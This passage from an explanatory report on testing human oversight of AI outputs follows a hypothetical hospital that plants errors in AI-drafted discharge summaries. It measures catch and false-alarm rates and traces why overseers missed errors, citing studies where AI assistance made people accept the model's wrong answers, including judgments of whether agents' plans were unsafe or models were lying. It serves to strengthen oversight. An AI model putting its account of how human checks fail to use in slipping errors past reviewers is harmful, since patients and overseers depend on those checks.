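and the effective sample falls from 75 to 60. The interval hardly changes here, but it would if the hospital gave all 15 doctors the same four faulty drafts. Writing more faulty drafts is much cheaper than recruiting more doctors, so next time the hospital should write more.

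### Results by user group and kind of error

The catch rate of 90% combines two groups and four kinds of error. Each overseer saw one error of each kind, so each group had 15 trials of each:

| Kind of error | Caught by doctors | Caught by nurses | Catch rate for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | 15 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 97% |
| False addition | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 93% |
| Missing allergy | 14 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 87% |
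| Missing follow-up | 13 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 83% |
| All four | 57 of 60 (95%) | 51 of 60 (85%) | 90% |

In the test, the doctors caught 95% of the errors and the nurses 85%. On the ward, the doctors receive 700 of the dangerous errors each year and the nurses 300. At these rates the doctors would miss 35 a year and the nurses 45, even though the nurses receive fewer than half as many. Together they would miss 80 of the 1,000, a catch rate of 92%. This is a better estimate for the hospital than the test average of 90%, because the test gave both groups the same number of errors and the ward doesn't.

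The hospital can't yet declare the doctors validated. With the same design effect of 1.6, their interval runs from 83% to 99%, so they could be well below the target. The nurses' interval runs from 70% to 93%, so the hospital can be fairly confident that they fall short.

If the hospital wants to claim that each group meets the criterion, it needs enough trials in each. The FDA similarly requires label studies to include enough people with low literacy to show whether they, too, understand the label. The agency's advice on multiple criteria also applies. If a study has to meet all of its criteria, each can keep the usual confidence level, but if meeting any one is enough, the company has to adjust the intervals because it has several chances to pass by luck.

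Nine of the 12 misses in the table were omissions, although omissions made up only half of the planted errors. If most of the AI system's real errors are omissions, the catch rate on the ward will be lower than in the test. But with only 30 trials of each kind of error, the interval for the catch rate is 66% to 93% for missing follow-ups and 83% to 99% for wrong values. Because these intervals overlap, the table is useful for deciding where to look for causes, but not for ranking the four kinds reliably.

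The hospital should be even more careful with individual nurses' results. A nurse who catches 90% of errors in the long run has a 34% chance of missing at least one of four errors, so a single miss is no reason to take a nurse off the rota.

### Separating skill from suspicion

Two hospitals could both report a catch rate of 90% even if doctors at one recognise wrong doses while doctors at the other reject so many drafts that they are bound to include most of the bad ones. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), who consider reliable error detection crucial for effective oversight, propose using signal detection theory to tell such cases apart. They distinguish sensitivity, or how well people can detect errors, from response bias, or how readily people report an error on the evidence they perceive.

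In the simplest version of the theory, the overseer sees some amount of evidence that each draft is wrong. Faulty drafts show more evidence on average than correct ones, but the amounts overlap because a correct draft can look suspicious and a faulty one can look ordinary. The overseer objects whenever the evidence exceeds a personal threshold, t.

Suppose the evidence from correct drafts follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the evidence from faulty drafts follows the same distribution shifted up by d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). Let z(x) be the point on the standard normal curve that has a share x of the curve below it. The false alarm rate F is the share of correct drafts above the threshold, so t = −z(F). The catch rate H is the share of faulty drafts above it, so z(H) = d′ − t. Combining the two gives the sensitivity:

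d′ = z(H) − z(F).

Response bias, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the two distributions to the threshold:

c = t − d′/2 = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2.

For the hospital, z(0.90) = 1.28 and z(0.05) = −1.64, so d′ = 2.9 and c = 0.18. A d′ of 2.9 is high, since zero would mean that overseers couldn't tell faulty drafts from correct ones. The positive c means they lean slightly towards letting drafts through.

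The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates why both numbers matter with two people in a memory test. One recognises 84% of the faces they saw earlier and wrongly claims to recognise 16% of new ones, while the other's rates are 98% and 50%. Both have a d′ of about 2, but the second person is readier to say yes. Averaging accuracy over old and new faces makes the second person's memory look worse, because they are right 74% of the time and the first person is right 84% of the time.

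The distinction helps the hospital predict what would happen if it told overseers to be more suspicious. If their sensitivity (d′) stayed at 2.9 and they lowered their threshold until they caught 95% of errors, their false alarm rate would rise from 5% to 10%. To catch 95% while keeping false alarms at 5%, they would need a d′ of 3.3, which would probably require better evidence, such as a screen that shows the chart beside the draft.

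Warnings about how dangerous errors are may shift overseers' threshold for flagging an error more than their sensitivity. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* notes that people can adjust their threshold according to the payoffs of catches and false alarms. In *Detecting Gender Discrimination* (2026), people judged whether company decisions were discriminatory. The amount of harm the decisions did had a large effect on participants' threshold (response bias) but only a small effect on their sensitivity. Those participants weren't checking an AI system, so the result may not apply to the hospital's overseers, but it is a reason to measure both threshold and sensitivity.

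Langer, Baum and Schlicker extend the approach to unfair outputs, but it works only if someone has first chosen a standard of fairness. Without one, nobody can tell whether an overseer's objection is a correct detection or a false alarm.

The theory assumes that evidence varies smoothly, but a nurse who never opens the allergy record has no evidence of a missing allergy, so a lower threshold won't help. The simple formulas also assume that the two distributions are equally wide, which is often untrue of real data. And d′ is undefined for anyone who catches every error. The encyclopedia describes a standard correction that subtracts half a catch, but with four planted errors this turns a perfect score into 87.5%, so the correction would largely determine d′. The hospital should therefore calculate d′ for each group rather than each person.

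### A limit on false alarms

An overseer who rejects everything would meet the 95% criterion, so the hospital also needs a limit on false alarms, which it can work out from the time available. If resolving a false alarm takes six minutes and the hospital can spare 500 hours a year, it can handle 5,000 false alarms. With 49,000 safe drafts a year, the limit is a false alarm rate of about 10%.

The overseers' false alarm rate was 5%. Repeated trials are a bigger problem here because each person reviewed many correct drafts. With 36 correct drafts each, even a within-person correlation of 0.05 gives a design effect of 1 + 35 × 0.05 = 2.75, and the interval runs from about 3% to 8%. The overseers therefore meet the false alarm limit. If they became suspicious enough to catch 95% of errors, their false alarm rate would be right at the limit, and no test of this size could show that it was below.

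Most false alarms only waste time, but some do harm. A 5% rate means 2,450 false alarms a year. If one of the 54 false alarms in the test changed a correct dose into a dangerous one, the same share would add about 45 dangerous errors a year, close to the hospital's total limit of 50. One case is far too few for a reliable estimate, but the hospital should count harmful changes separately and include them in that limit.

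### Comparing oversight with no oversight

The hospital should also ask how much the check improves patient outcomes compared with no check, because adding a human to a decision process does not in itself ensure better outcomes (EDPS, 2025).

Oversight reduces the number of dangerous errors only if

N × H > M × F × h,

where N is the number of dangerous drafts, H the catch rate, M the number of safe drafts, F the false alarm rate and h the share of false alarms that create a dangerous error. At present the hospital's overseers remove about 920 errors a year and, on the pessimistic assumption above, add 45. Without them, 1,000 dangerous summaries a year would go out, compared with about 125 with them. They fail the hospital's criterion but are still well worth having.

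This could change as the AI system improves. If only one draft in 1,000 were dangerous, there would be 50 dangerous drafts a year. Overseers with the same catch rate and false alarm rate as in the test would remove about 46 errors and add about 46. The hospital would be paying for thousands of hours of checking with no reduction in dangerous errors.

The hospital needs a different comparison when it wants to change how people check, for instance by cutting the doctors' time from four minutes to three. FDA's *Comparative Analyses and Related Comparative Use Human Factors Studies* (2017), a draft guidance for makers of generic products such as auto-injectors, describes a suitable design. The maker sets a margin, d, in advance and has to show that users' error rate with the generic exceeds their error rate with the original by no more than d. Ideally each participant uses both products, in random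 order, so that differences between people largely cancel out. The hospital would need to give its doctors different drafts for each time limit, since they would remember the errors.

In the FDA's examples, a study with a margin of 10 percentage points needs 45 to 155 people for about an 80% chance of success. It needs the fewest people when errors are rare and the same people tend to succeed or fail with both products.

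In *It's Hip to be Square!*, a consultant's slide presentation, Mehrzad objects that such margins can be arbitrary, that the samples are too large and that the method reduces use to passing or failing. These complaints are fair, but Mehrzad's alternative is worse. Mehrzad would test 15 people per group and conclude that there was no difference if the result was not statistically significant. In one example, experienced users made five errors with the original and eight with the generic, which Mehrzad counts as no difference. Tests with groups this small can easily miss a real difference of that size. By the same reasoning, a hospital could conclude that any cut in checking time was harmless if it tested few enough doctors.

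The hospital can base the margin on how many missed errors it tolerates, so that the choice isn't arbitrary. A margin of ten percentage points would allow 100 more missed errors a year, twice the hospital's entire tolerance. Two points would allow 20 more, which it might accept. But the required sample size is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so cutting the margin from ten points to two takes about 25 times as many people, more than 1,000 even in the most favourable of the FDA's examples. The hospital doesn't have that many overseers, so it can't use this method to show that three minutes are as safe as four.

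## Finding out why overseers missed errors

The hospital's overseers missed 12 of the 120 planted errors, too many to meet its criterion. The hospital has to find out how each miss happened before it can decide what to change. Suppose two nurses each release a summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy. One never opened the allergy record, while the other had the previous patient's record open by mistake. A reminder to open the record would not help the second nurse.

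After a validation test, the FDA wants device makers to find the root cause of every use error or problem, meaning the feature of the design, training or working conditions that led to it. Analysts reconstruct what the participant saw and did, find the step that failed, interview the participant, identify the cause and judge how much harm could result. The maker then corrects the design and tests it again.

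### Reconstructing the check

An observer can often see a use error as it happens, for example when a nurse connects a tube to the wrong port. A missed AI error is much harder to see because the nurse reads, scrolls through and releases the summary as they would a correct one. The hospital therefore needs a detailed record of each session.

In *Evaluating the Safety and Usability of an Over-the-Counter Medical Device*, a study of a product for people with hearing loss, a researcher reviewed the session videos, traced each participant's steps and coded every deviation as a use error, even a click on the wrong menu item. The hospital can do the same with screen recordings and software logs, which show which records an overseer opened, what they changed and whether they released the summary.

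The analyst then looks for the earliest step that failed: noticing that something needs checking, finding independent evidence, comparing it with the draft, judging the difference or acting on it. If a nurse spent 90 seconds in the drug chart and never opened the allergy record, they couldn't have compared the allergies. If the allergy record was open for ten seconds, the log can't show whether the nurse read it, so the analyst has to ask them.

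### Interviewing the overseer

The FDA advises interviewers to start with the device as a whole and then go through each critical task. They should ask about every error they observed, using neutral questions such as "What happened? How did that happen?", and accept the answers without judgment. "Why didn't you check the allergies?" is a bad question because it is accusatory and assumes the nurse didn't check. "How did you check this summary?" allows the nurse to explain that they checked the wrong patient's record.

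An interviewer who asks about a missing allergy before everyone has taken the test reveals a planted error. Device makers usually don't have this problem, but the hospital can solve it by interviewing each participant twice. After a participant's last session, the interviewer asks how they checked several drafts, some correct and some faulty, without saying which were faulty. Once everyone has finished, the interviewer shows each participant the errors they missed and asks what happened.

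By the time of the interview, the nurse may have forgotten the draft, so it helps to replay the screen recording. But the FDA warns that participants sometimes give an unhelpful explanation for their error or can't explain it at all. Their reasons can also differ from what the observer assumed. The analyst should use the log to establish what the nurse opened and the interview to learn the nurse's reasons.

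A second look at the draft can also help show why a nurse missed an error. In *A Companion App to Support Rheumatology Patients Treated with Certolizumab Pegol*, Domańska, Vansant and Mountian (2020) tested a phone app with 15 patients and let those who made a use error try the task again. None of the 12 repeat attempts had an error. In the final interview, the hospital could return the draft to the nurse, say that it contains a dangerous error and ask them to find it. A nurse who finds it within a minute had the knowledge to catch it but probably didn't look in the right place. One who still can't find it may need a clearer screen or a pharmacist's help. The second look shouldn't change the score, because nobody on the ward tells nurses which drafts are wrong.

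### Identifying the cause and the potential harm

"The nurse was careless" is not a useful root cause, because it doesn't identify anything the hospital can redesign. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a user is interrupted while entering a patient's data and leaves some fields blank without realising it. The FDA attributes this to the device's failure to inform the user about the blank fields, and suggests adding an alert. A hospital can't stop phones from ringing on a ward, but it can have the software show which parts of a check are unfinished.

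Analysts can disagree about causes. Domańska and colleagues sorted 13 use errors into problems of perception, cognition or both, and judged that the app's interface had contributed to eight. Two patients failed to register a second injection because they didn't see the "Add Another" button, but the researchers judged that the interface had contributed to only one of these errors. They may have had good reasons, but the published table doesn't make them clear. At the hospital, two analysts should independently classify each miss and then discuss their differences.

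The analysts also have to judge how much harm each cause could do, because the FDA uses this to decide which problems need correcting first. All 12 misses involved critical errors, but some of their causes could affect more patients than others. For example, a confusing release button could lead a nurse to accidentally send out any error she has found, including a fatal overdose. The button might need correcting before a problem that caused three misses but affects only one kind of error.

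### Close calls and test artefacts

A close call is a use error that the user notices and corrects before it causes harm. If a nurse releases a faulty summary but realises the mistake and recalls the summary in time, the hospital records a catch. But the next nurse might not notice the mistake, so the analyst should investigate the close call as if it were a miss.

Device studies differ in how they treat close calls and difficulties. In *Validating the Safe and Effective Use of a Neurorehabilitation System (InTandem)*, a study of a system that helps people walk after a stroke, the moderator asked about the causes of close calls and difficulties on critical tasks as well as use errors. *Usability vulnerabilities of elderly adults in at-home COVID-19 self-test kits* left close calls and difficulties out of the final analysis because there were so few and the researchers considered them unreliable.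 Leaving them out makes sense for calculating an error rate, but it discards clues about the design. One participant had difficulty interpreting a faint positive result, and a user who mistook such a result for a negative could infect other people.

Sometimes the test itself causes an error. The FDA calls this a test artefact and gives the example of a participant who didn't check a component's expiry date because they didn't expect a test to include expired parts. The agency accepts this explanation if the interview shows that the conditions causing the error were unlike those in actual use. If a maker attributes many errors to test artefacts, the test was probably too unrealistic and may need repeating.

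The expiry-date example is a poor guide for AI oversight because a doctor who similarly says they assumed the draft was right is describing automation bias, which the test is meant to detect. The hospital should call a miss an artefact of the test only if it can identify a plausible cause that existed in the test but not on the ward, such as an allergy record that failed to load in the test software. Lack of time would not count if the hospital gave doctors the same four minutes they have on the ward.

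The same rule should apply to catches. If a doctor found a wrong dose because the inserted number was in a different font, that catch is also an artefact. A hospital that looked for artefacts only among the misses could raise its catch rate without any improvement in oversight. For instance, removing three of the 12 misses would raise the rate from 90% to 92%. The hospital should therefore report the catch rate both with and without suspected artefacts.

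### How people checking AI-written code missed its defects

*Looks Fine to Me* is an unusually detailed study of where people's checks fail. Dissanayake and colleagues asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to build small programs with an AI coding agent. Each participant did six tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct program, one with a silent defect and one that visibly failed. Participants had to get each program through automatic checks before handing it over. The programs with silent defects passed, but the instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

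In one task, the program had to add up gym members' charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this. But a participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see a balance equal to the charge instead of zero.

The researchers had usable results for 71 tasks with silent defects. Participants did some checking beyond the automatic checks in 65 of these tasks, tested something relevant to the task's requirements in 40, produced evidence that revealed the defect in 35, and recognised the defect in 30. They fixed 26 of those 30 defects. They also fixed two others without going through all of these steps, at least one of them by reading the code directly, which brought the total to 28, or 39% of the 71.

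| Where the check ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only generic checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect after a relevant check | 26 |
| Fixed the defect in another way | 2 |

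Of the 43 failures, 29 happened because the participant never tested anything relevant. Many of these participants were busy checking but had not worked out what might be wrong. In another five cases, the participant misread evidence that was on the screen. More testing would probably not have prevented these five failures, because such participants need help interpreting what they see.

Skill made a difference. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents showed no such relationship, so a hospital shouldn't assume that its most frequent AI users are its best overseers. The defect itself mattered even more:

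| Program | Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class timetable | Merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Attendance list | Drops members from all but one of their classes | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Equipment status | Keeps the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Waiting list | Keeps the first request listed instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
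| Class labels | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different labels | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Billing | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen their first-round results. They did extra checking about equally often in both rounds (about 92% of tasks in the first and 91% in the second), but they recognised the defect in 54% of tasks in the second round, up from 31%. The share of tasks in which they did a relevant check also rose, from 50% to 63%, although that increase could be due to chance.

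It's unclear how much of the improvement would last outside a test. One participant said the first results "made me think that there might be a trap", a suspicion that could fade at work. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The extra care may therefore fade quickly, though the 1 of 11 result comes from just six people.

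The study has other limits. The tasks were short, the researchers had chosen the defects, and participants were aged 19 to 35. One participant said the tasks felt low stakes and they would check more if the work were serious. Success ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the defect, so the overall figure of 39% would have been different with another set of six. The hospital can't use it to predict how often programmers, let alone doctors, will catch errors at work. The sequence of failures is more useful, because the hospital can look for the same sequence in its own test.

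### Why activity, confidence and approvals are poor substitutes

*Looks Fine to Me* shows that how busy overseers are, how confident they feel and how many outputs they approve can be misleading substitutes for a catch rate. These measures are tempting because organisations often have them already and can collect them easily, without planting errors.

Participants did extra checking in 92% of the silent-defect tasks but fixed only 39% of the defects, so counting checks would have been a poor measure of how well they caught errors. Typing and mouse movements were also poor measures. Allowing for the time each task took, participants typed and moved the mouse about as much on silently defective programs as on correct ones. Those who fixed a defect spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Rewarding constant activity might therefore discourage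 the overseers who were doing the job properly. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably distinguish success from failure either.

The best behavioural clue was time on task. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. But some of the extra time may be a result of finding the defect, since participants then had to fix it. If a hospital set a minimum reading time, doctors might just leave the draft open while doing something else.

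Confidence was also a poor guide. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the unresolved silent-defect tasks that had confidence ratings. Average confidence barely changed in the second round, even though participants had seen their earlier failures. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative. The 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness an average of 0.93 points higher on the task they got right. But people who generally gave themselves higher ratings weren't reliably more thorough. The hospital could therefore use a doctor's thoroughness ratings to choose which of that doctor's drafts to discuss in an interview, but not to compare doctors.

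Other research supports this. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), people with little experience of making charts used ChatGPT to make them. They rated their confidence in the results at 3.73 out of 5 on average, and some praised the clarity of charts whose design flaws they hadn't recognised. They tended to react only when something seemed to have gone wrong. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) found that people's confidence in their ability to check AI solutions substantially exceeded their ability to identify wrong ones, and concluded that organisations can't safely treat such confidence as evidence of adequate checking.

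Approval records are weaker still, because they look the same whether or not the overseer missed an error. All these data can help an analyst reconstruct a miss, but they can't show that an overseer would catch an error, because the organisation first has to know there was one.

### The hospital's 12 misses

After going through the logs and interviews, the hospital's analysts classify the misses by the step that failed and propose a correction for each:

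| What went wrong | Misses | Errors involved | Proposed correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never opened the source record | 5 | 3 missing allergies, 2 missing follow-ups | Copy allergies and outstanding tests directly from the record into the summary |
| Opened the record but overlooked the mismatch | 4 | 1 missing allergy, 2 missing follow-ups, 1 false addition | Show each entry in the draft beside the matching entry in the record |
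| Saw the mismatch but judged it harmless | 2 | 1 missing follow-up, 1 false addition | Hold the summary until someone resolves the mismatch against the record |
| Flagged the error but released the summary by mistake | 1 | 1 wrong value | Block release while a flag is open |

All five overseers who never opened the source record missed an omission. In the interviews, they said nothing in the draft had made them think of allergies or outstanding tests. The hospital could block the signature until they open both records, but then they might open and close them without reading. It would be safer to have ordinary software, instead of the AI system, copy the allergies and outstanding tests from the record into the summary, so the AI system can no longer leave them out.

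This change would also deal with the other four omissions, which overseers missed for different reasons. The hospital might not have noticed this if it had looked only at the failed steps. The change follows the device makers' order of preference, which puts safer design before warnings and training. It won't help if the record itself is incomplete, for example because a doctor mentioned an allergy only in a note. The hospital also can't claim that its overseers have become better at finding omissions, because the change mostly removes the need to find them.

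The four people who overlooked a mismatch had the evidence open in another program and had to remember each entry while switching between windows. A side-by-side view would make the comparison easier. The software could also highlight differences, although overseers may then trust anything it doesn't highlight. If too many highlights are harmless, overseers might start ignoring them all. In another of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a user ignores a genuine warning that a device is overheating because the device has given so many false alarms. A formative test of the new screen should therefore include both unhighlighted errors and harmless differences that the software highlights.

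The two people who judged a mismatch harmless had plausible reasons. A nurse saw a blood thinner that wasn't in the chart and assumed a doctor had prescribed it that morning. A doctor noticed that the draft didn't mention a biopsy but assumed the clinic would follow up on the result. Neither confirmed the assumption. A rule requiring every such mismatch to be resolved before release would spare overseers from guessing but would delay some patients. The hospital needs to test whether people follow the rule on a busy afternoon.

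In the last miss, a nurse spotted a wrong dose, flagged it for a doctor and then pressed "Complete", thinking this would send the flag, but it released the summary. According to the logs, three other nurses had made the same mistake but recalled the summary in time. The hospital had scored these close calls as catches. Four people misunderstanding the same button is strong evidence of a design flaw, even though it caused only one miss. The hospital should rename the button and have the software block release until a doctor has dealt with the flag.

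The hospital then has to test the corrected process and check whether it creates new problems. For example, nurses might stop flagging doubtful doses if every flag keeps a patient waiting for a doctor. Under the FDA's approach, the retest can focus on the parts of the task that the changes affect. The FDA doesn't accept a device maker's promise to correct a dangerous flaw in a later version, and by the same standard, the hospital can't treat a vendor's promise of a better screen next year as validation of its oversight.

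### Why "more training" needs evidence of its own

A hospital that responds to missed errors with training should have data showing that the training works, as the FDA expects device makers to have. Training is an attractive response because the hospital can arrange it within a week without the vendor's help.

Training works only if a lack of knowledge or skill caused the miss. The nurse who pressed "Complete" already knew the dose was wrong. Some people know they should check and choose not to. In interviews Dissanayake and colleagues held before their main experiment, one AI user described careless acceptance of AI output as "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Another said that when they were busy, they might not even notice doing it. A lecture on automation bias may not help either of them much. In the experiment, participants had been told that the automatic checks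 were incomplete, but in six of the silent-defect tasks they still relied on those checks alone.

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* calls for explicit training in evaluating AI solutions. Such training may well help, but overconfidence among people who check AI solutions is evidence of a problem and doesn't show that training would solve it.

Testers can also easily mistake chance for a training effect. Suppose every nurse catches 85% of errors in the long run. If each of the 15 nurses is tested on four errors, about seven will miss at least one and so score 75% or less. If the hospital trains only those seven and tests them again, they will average about 85% even if the training was useless. They may do better still because they now expect planted errors.

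A fairer trial would train a randomly chosen half of the nurses and test both halves several weeks later with new drafts, but the hospital has too few nurses to detect a modest benefit. Even if it tested all 15 again after training and they caught 55 of 60 errors instead of 51, the improvement would be about 7 percentage points. Treating the two tests as separate samples, with the same design effect of 1.6, the 95% confidence interval would run from a decline of about 8 points to an improvement of about 21.

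The hospital needs much less evidence to show that the blocked release button works. It can flag a summary, try to release it and see whether the software refuses. It still has to watch how nurses respond to the change, but it doesn't need to estimate how much they remember from a course. The hospital can add training to such corrections, particularly where nurses lack knowledge about a drug, but it shouldn't count on training to reduce missed errors until it has measured the effect.

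## What tests of people checking AI outputs have found

In studies from 2026, people checking AI outputs caught anywhere from about a fifth of errors to more than four-fifths. A hospital can't use these published rates instead of testing its own overseers, mostly because the researchers were asking other questions. But the studies show which errors people tend to miss and which changes to the checking process have helped.

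### Doctors checking discharge summaries

The trial closest to the hospital's situation, described by Yesil, took place in a children's emergency department. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to receive discharge documents either built from standard templates or drafted by an AI system, and the analysis included 117 cases. Clinicians checked the 58 AI drafts before signing them. They caught only 6 of the 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations but removed 18 of the 22 statements the system had added without support in the record.

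The catch rate was therefore 27% for wrongly expanded abbreviations and 82% for invented statements in the same set of drafts. If each error counts as an independent trial, the 95% confidence intervals are 13% to 48% and 61% to 93%. These don't overlap, so the difference is probably real. An invented statement may stand out to a doctor who has just treated the child, whereas a wrong expansion replaces something that belongs in the text. For example, if a draft expands "MS" to "multiple sclerosis" when the doctor meant "mitral stenosis", the sentence still looks complete.

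The trial's great advantage as a validation test is that real clinicians checked a real system's errors during their normal work. However, Yesil gives no false alarm rate, and the trial provides little evidence about dangerous errors. The researchers found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any of the 117 final records, so the abbreviations that remained were apparently not critical errors. This result is also weak evidence of safety, because with no serious discrepancy in 58 AI-drafted records, the true rate could still be about 5%, or 2,500 of the hospital's 50,000 summaries a year.

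A South Korean study shows that whether human checking appears to improve documents can depend on what researchers compare them with. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six emergency physicians wrote notes for 50 cases, with and without AI drafts. According to JUCM, an urgent care journal, the notes they wrote with AI drafts scored 4.23 out of 5 for completeness, compared with 4.03 for notes they wrote alone and 4.34 for the unedited AI drafts. The physicians' editing made the drafts slightly less complete, although some of what they cut may have been unnecessary.

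A hospital could fairly cite the first comparison as proof that its doctors and its AI system work well together, but not as proof that the doctors' checks work, because the improvement may have come entirely from the AI's drafts. Average quality scores also can't show whether anyone caught a particular wrong dose.

### Experts checking AI scores

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) planted errors much as the hospital did. Twelve people with university degrees and teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. In a second round, they saw an AI judge's score and reasons for each quality, rated how much they agreed, and could change their own scores. The researchers had altered 34 of the 120 AI scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, and later excluded eight of the altered scores as invalid. They warned participants in the instructions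 that the AI could be wrong but didn't mention planted errors.

The experts disagreed with 44% of the 26 remaining planted errors and with 10% of the 80 AI scores that were about right. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points and 55% of those that were off by four, the largest error possible on this scale.

This study comes closer to a validation test than most, because it reports both rates and the researchers knew where the errors were. Its weak point is the answer key. When the experts rated the videos without AI, they agreed only moderately (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A single researcher, who had seen the AI's comments, then settled the reference scores. The experts' ability to tell good AI scores from bad ones hardly changed when Dong and colleagues instead used averages of the experts' own first ratings as the reference.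 Still, a video's pacing can't be checked against a chart the way a drug dose can, so some of the "misses" may be reasonable differences of opinion.

The experts changed their own scores in only 21% of cases where the AI score was a planted error, and in 17% where it was right. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognised a problem without changing their ratings. Their situation differs from that of the nurse who flagged a wrong dose and then released the summary, because the experts had recorded their own scores before they saw the AI's. If their score was right and the AI's was wrong, they should have left theirs alone. The hospital's doctors work on the AI's draft itself, so if they do nothing, the draft goes out with the error in it.

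Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether it matters that a mistake comes from an AI system. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with an incorrect grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw work that deserved an 8, and others saw work that deserved a 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the grade came from either a colleague or an AI system, and then asked for the teacher's own grade.

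If every teacher had left the 5 in place, the average distance from the fair grade would have been three points. When the grade was too harsh, the average distance was 1.38 points if teachers thought the grade came from a colleague and 1.58 if they thought it came from AI. After adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and other characteristics, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the distance was 22% larger for AI. When the grade was too generous, they found no reliable difference between the two labels.

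The study's explanation is less convincing than its result. It attributes most of the effect to teachers seeing the AI as a competent grader, but on average the teachers rated the supposed human colleague as more competent. They also gave these ratings after grading the work, so some may have been justifying what they had already done.

The study randomly assigned 1,339 working teachers, which makes it a strong experiment on labels, but it would be a poor validation test. Each teacher saw one item, and every grade was wrong, so the study can't measure false alarms. Although each exercise came with a list showing which answers were correct, which is far more help than an overseer normally gets, the teachers left a good part of the error in place.

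The two studies differ on whether scores that are too generous or too harsh are harder to correct. The EduPanel experts caught 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh. The Greek teachers who saw an AI label gave grades further from the fair one when the AI was too generous (1.81 points) than when it was too harsh (1.58). The hospital should therefore plant both doses that are too low and doses that are too high, and report the results for each separately.

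### AI assistance for overseers

An organisation whose overseers miss too many errors may consider giving them an AI assistant. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, with 416 people recruited online. Sampura Research led the project, with co-authors from Stanford University, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. The 3,957 questions included whether a statement was true, whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe and whether an AI model was lying. At least three people answered each question under each condition, and their most common answer counted as the group's.

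Some people worked alone. Others saw up to three possible answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, in random order and with short reasons. In a third condition, Google's Gemini split the question into parts, filled in the parts where its confidence was high and left the rest to the person.

The researchers also had both models answer the questions by themselves. Of the questions Sonnet got wrong, the groups answered 36.7% correctly without help but only 20.6% with Sonnet's suggestions. For the questions Gemini got wrong, the share fell from 36.2% without help to 21.8% with Gemini's suggestions. Yet overall accuracy hardly changed, at 62.5% without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5% with Gemini's.

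Overall accuracy was stable because the assistance also made people agree more often with right answers. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of the questions. On those, the groups' accuracy fell by 16.1 percentage points, and on the other 65.3% it rose by 7.3. The overall change was therefore

0.347 × (−16.1) + 0.653 × 7.3 = −0.8 percentage points.

If Sonnet had been wrong on only 2% of the questions and the two effects had stayed the same, overall accuracy would have risen by nearly seven points even though people would have corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. An organisation that measured only accuracy would have judged the assistance a success.

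People seemed to favour the same wrong answers as the model. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, participants who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on questions about lying and 16% on questions about emotional conversations. Random picks would have been right at least a third of the time. Gemini's method was meant to leave the uncertain parts to people, but on questions about different cultures it filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed AI answers.

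The drop from 36.7% to 20.6% is a reason for caution about assistants, but neither figure is a catch rate in the hospital's sense. People without help never saw the AI's answer, so they weren't checking it. People with help may have seen a different answer from the one the model gave alone, partly because on two sets of questions the model could search the web only when working alone. Shi and colleagues describe their comparison as observational, so other differences between the conditions could explain part of the drop. They chose questions that AI often gets wrong and accepted datasets in which up to 10% of the reference answers might be mistaken, so some of the answers counted as AI errors were probably correct.

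Assistance worked much better on some questions than on others. Both methods raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on a set about bias and fairness, while Sonnet's suggestions lowered it by 26 points on a set of factual questions. On detailed plans for unsafe actions, people correctly judged 89.7% of them without help, 81.2% with Sonnet and 84.9% with Gemini.

An AI assistant can also catch errors that people miss. One EduPanel video on cell division put DNA copying in the wrong phase. All 12 experts initially accepted the explanation, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it, but the AI judge flagged the mistake. When the experts saw unaltered AI scores, their average error fell from 0.87 points to 0.73. Some of that improvement may have come from rating the same videos twice, and the improvement was smaller when the researchers used reference scores that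 did not depend on the AI.

Other comparisons have found no benefit from AI assistance. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) studied teams that checked whether social science results could be reproduced. According to the title, people with AI help did better than teams led by AI, but no better than people without it. The hospital should therefore run a separate test of the checking process with an AI assistant, including some cases in which the assistant is wrong.

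### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

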